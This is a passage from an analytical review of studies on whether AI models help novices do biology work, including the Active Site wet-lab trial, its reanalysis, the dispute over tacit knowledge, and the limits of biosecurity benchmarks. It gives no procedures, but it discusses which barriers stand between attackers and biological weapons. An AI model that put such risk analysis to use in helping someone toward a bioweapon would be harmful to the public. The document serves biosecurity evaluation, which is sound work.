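The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. In molecular biology the models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the novices' score, so the novices were not making full use of the models.

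Long-Form Virology was the only set on which AI did not help participants. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper for that problem, and they suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage. If so, much of AI's benefit on the other sets came from helping participants find the right information. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

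Only ten people, none with a scientific or technical background, answered the six sets of written questions. The other 47 did the computing tasks, usually one each. The ten worked both with and without AI, so differences in their ability mostly cancel out, but ten people are too few to show how novices in general would do. Most were hourly staff with no bonus for correct answers, and they may have given up quickly when they had only a search engine.

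### Novices at the bench

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 succeeded on the first attempt, versus one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck.

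An earlier version of the AI system, which could use sound and video, often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to go away when the researchers switched to o1, but o1's long answers slowed people down.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial by the research group Active Site. The group recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no instruction in laboratory methods, and had to work out the procedures and materials themselves.

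The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the developers' usual safety filters. The trial had five harmless tasks. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. Together, these three stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

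| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |
| Estimate for a typical task, from all five tasks | not applicable | not applicable | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

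Hong and colleagues chose the first outcome as their main one in advance, and it shows no sign that AI helped. The better result for cell culture calls for some caution. The p-values come from one-sided tests, which check only for improvement with AI, and the lower one excludes people who dropped out or missed sessions. The researchers chose the combined estimate after seeing how few people had finished. It gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps, with a likely gain much smaller than the one on written tasks.

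There were other signs of a modest benefit. More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and the group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls this a positive but not statistically significant trend.

### How much the bench trial rules out

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

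The trial is more informative about the size of the gain in percentage points. By a standard approximation, the results fit anything from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 7. Biology experts and skilled forecasters had predicted a gain of 15 points, from a 12% success rate without AI to 27% with it. The results make a gain that large very unlikely. A gain of 7 points remains possible and would roughly double the number of novices who succeed.

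Active Site made the work easier than it would be for real attackers by supplying the laboratory and materials, splitting the work into separate tasks and simplifying some of them. But real attackers could work longer hours, get help from other people and use better tools. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before it began and fixed their analysis plan before they knew who had used AI, which left little room for the funders' interests to affect the main result.

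### Why large gains on paper shrank in the laboratory

The written study and the Active Site trial used models of the same generation, so better models do not explain the larger gains in the written study. One difference is that novices without AI had time to catch up in the laboratory, where they had eight weeks and unlimited attempts and could learn from each failure. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. AI seems to have saved people time more than it helped them do things they could not have done without it.

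Laboratory work also has many steps, which makes a gain on one of them hard to see in the final result. Suppose a project needs one correct written decision and then three practical steps, each of which novices get right half the time. If AI raises success on the decision from 20% to 60%, success on the whole project rises from 2.5% to 7.5%. A trial of this size would probably miss that five-point difference. But the number of successes would still triple, so the extra steps cannot fully explain why the combined estimate was only 1.42.

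Hong and colleagues also suggest that novices use AI less well than the experts who write test questions. Experts include the details that matter in their questions, while a novice has to notice those details, ask about them and recognise a wrong answer. In the AI group, 40% of people never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong. Yet people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows a technique better than text.

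The AI's advice was also often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) presents a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. The reanalysis concentrated on the DNA task, in which people had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling anything, a choice that takes no manual skill.

In the AI group, only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) finished the task. The original count gave a success rate of 21% because it included all 56 people who had requested the correct materials, many of whom had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. The lower rate made practical skill look like the main obstacle.

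The 41% comes from only 29 people, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 60%. People who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so a better plan might not have helped the others as much. Even so, the reanalysis shows that a good part of the failure happened during planning, where AI should be strong. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants.

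### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Some researchers think that hands-on skill is still the main barrier to biological weapons, and that high test scores therefore overstate the danger. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skills come from working alongside a mentor and that assessments of AI risk leave these skills out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also counts a lack of tacit knowledge and experimental skill among the significant barriers for non-experts.

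The Active Site trial is their best evidence. Participants had a good laboratory, eight weeks and models that beat specialists on written tests, but 94% failed to complete the core tasks. Trained scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI widely but get less help from it in the laboratory.

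But the trial does not show that a lack of tacit knowledge caused the failures, since wrong advice caused some of them. The cell culture result also weakens the argument about tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it without AI or a teacher.

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND take the opposite view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). They argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge and on inadequate benchmarks, and so create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. Drawing on this case and on past efforts to document virus production, they list the factors that make technical projects succeed and argue that a language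 model can put those factors into words.

Brent and McKelvey also questioned three 2024 models, including Llama 3.1 405B, about producing a dangerous virus. They judged the answers accurate and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated user in developing a weapon. Meta's planning study had found no significant uplift from the same Llama model. Both findings can be true, because a determined person might have found equally accurate guidance online.

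The weak point in Brent and McKelvey's argument is that nobody followed the models' guidance in a laboratory. In the Active Site trial, people followed advice from newer models on safer tasks, and the advice was often wrong. Someone who knows the subject can also steer a conversation towards the right answer in a way that a novice can't. The Norwegian case shows that one determined person can learn difficult practical work, but it doesn't show how many others tried and failed. Making an explosive is also different from working with living cells.

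SecureBio's staff have tried to make the dispute more precise by distinguishing between the skills that people call tacit. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. By their estimate, learning to carry out a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to harm require only the basic skills, and point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022.

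Most of those graduates had teachers and procedures that already worked, so their success is weak evidence about how someone would do learning alone. The Active Site trial fits the general idea better than the degree figures do, because novices often mastered a basic technique in eight weeks but rarely completed the whole sequence. Revill and Jefferson add that information technology has already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge, which is consistent with how much the trial's participants liked YouTube.

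On this evidence, hands-on skill is a real barrier, but a lower one than the 94% failure rate suggests, and part of what looked like poor technique resulted from poor advice. So Brent and McKelvey are right that a developer should not rely on the need for tacit knowledge to make a capable model safe, but their evidence does not establish that the models of 2024 could enable a novice to complete the work.

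### Low scores as evidence of safety

Developers cite low test scores as evidence that a model is safe to release, and high scores as evidence that it may be dangerous. The trials support the first inference better than the second.

Models with high scores in mid-2025 gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory, so a model with clearly less knowledge would probably give even less. OpenAI was reassured by gpt-oss's poor results at debugging protocols. The reanalysis of the DNA task supports a step in that reasoning, because it confirms that bad written advice can stop people before their practical skill matters.

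A low score is reassuring only if the test covers something an attacker would need, and the Active Site trial shows how easily a test can miss it. One of the trial's organisers wrote in a METR post (2026) that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Many participants in the AI group still chose the wrong DNA, even though they had access to o3 and other leading models. A developer that tested only the choice of DNA would have underestimated how much the models could help with growing cells.

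### High scores as evidence of danger

A high score does not show that a novice could use the model's knowledge. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews the gap between what biosecurity tests measure and an estimate of real risk. The problem also appears outside biology. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a study of AI agents working with an atomic-force microscope, in which good answers to questions about the field did not reliably lead to competent laboratory work.

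Scores also fall when the questions become more like real work. *LABBench2* (2026), a successor to the LAB-Bench questions that OpenAI and Meta used, asks for open-ended answers in more realistic settings, and models were 26% to 46% less accurate on it. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), an unrelated test by the start-up Gamow Labs, gives AI agents real laboratory records and asks what the scientists should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 40% of the marking criteria. On *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to design experiments in simulations of real laboratories, the best model scored below 50 out of 100.

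These results give reason to doubt that a high score on exam-style questions means competence in the laboratory, but they aren't strong evidence of safety either. An attacker may only need to follow a known procedure, which is easier than choosing the next experiment in original research. In Reilly and colleagues' test, one-sentence hints were enough to show that the agents had the knowledge they had seemed to lack. A user with some training could supply such hints, and none of the three trials tested people like that.

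Even clear proof that AI helps with laboratory work would not translate directly into danger. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to imagine a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### When every model scores high

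Low scores are more useful evidence than high ones, but leading models now rarely produce them. In SecureBio's April 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on all four question sets, except for one expert on one set who had answered only two of its questions. A test is saturated when models score too high for it to separate them usefully. According to METR's post, companies could once use below-expert scores to help rule out risk, but this no longer works for most biology benchmarks.

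Harder tests can make scores low again for a while. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks on interpreting raw laboratory data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that tests built from published charts and images may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. But according to METR, models beat most new benchmarks within months. A newer test is also useful for safety only if it measures something an attacker needs.

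The bench results are also less reassuring as models get stronger. The models that gave novices little help date from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. If wrong advice held participants back, a model that makes fewer mistakes should help them more. How much more depends on the number who would still fail for lack of practical skill, which the reanalysis could not show.

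METR's post proposes running large laboratory trials about twice a year to check whether the cheaper tests are still informative. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure of $2.9 million for creating LAB-Bench, but it took four people more than a year, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running.

METR limits this proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, so a developer of open-weight models would need the result before release. It could partly rely on a trial of an earlier closed model that was at least as capable, since open models tend to reach the same test scores as closed ones several months later. That comparison would still omit any capabilities people could add by fine-tuning the open model, which Active Site did not test.
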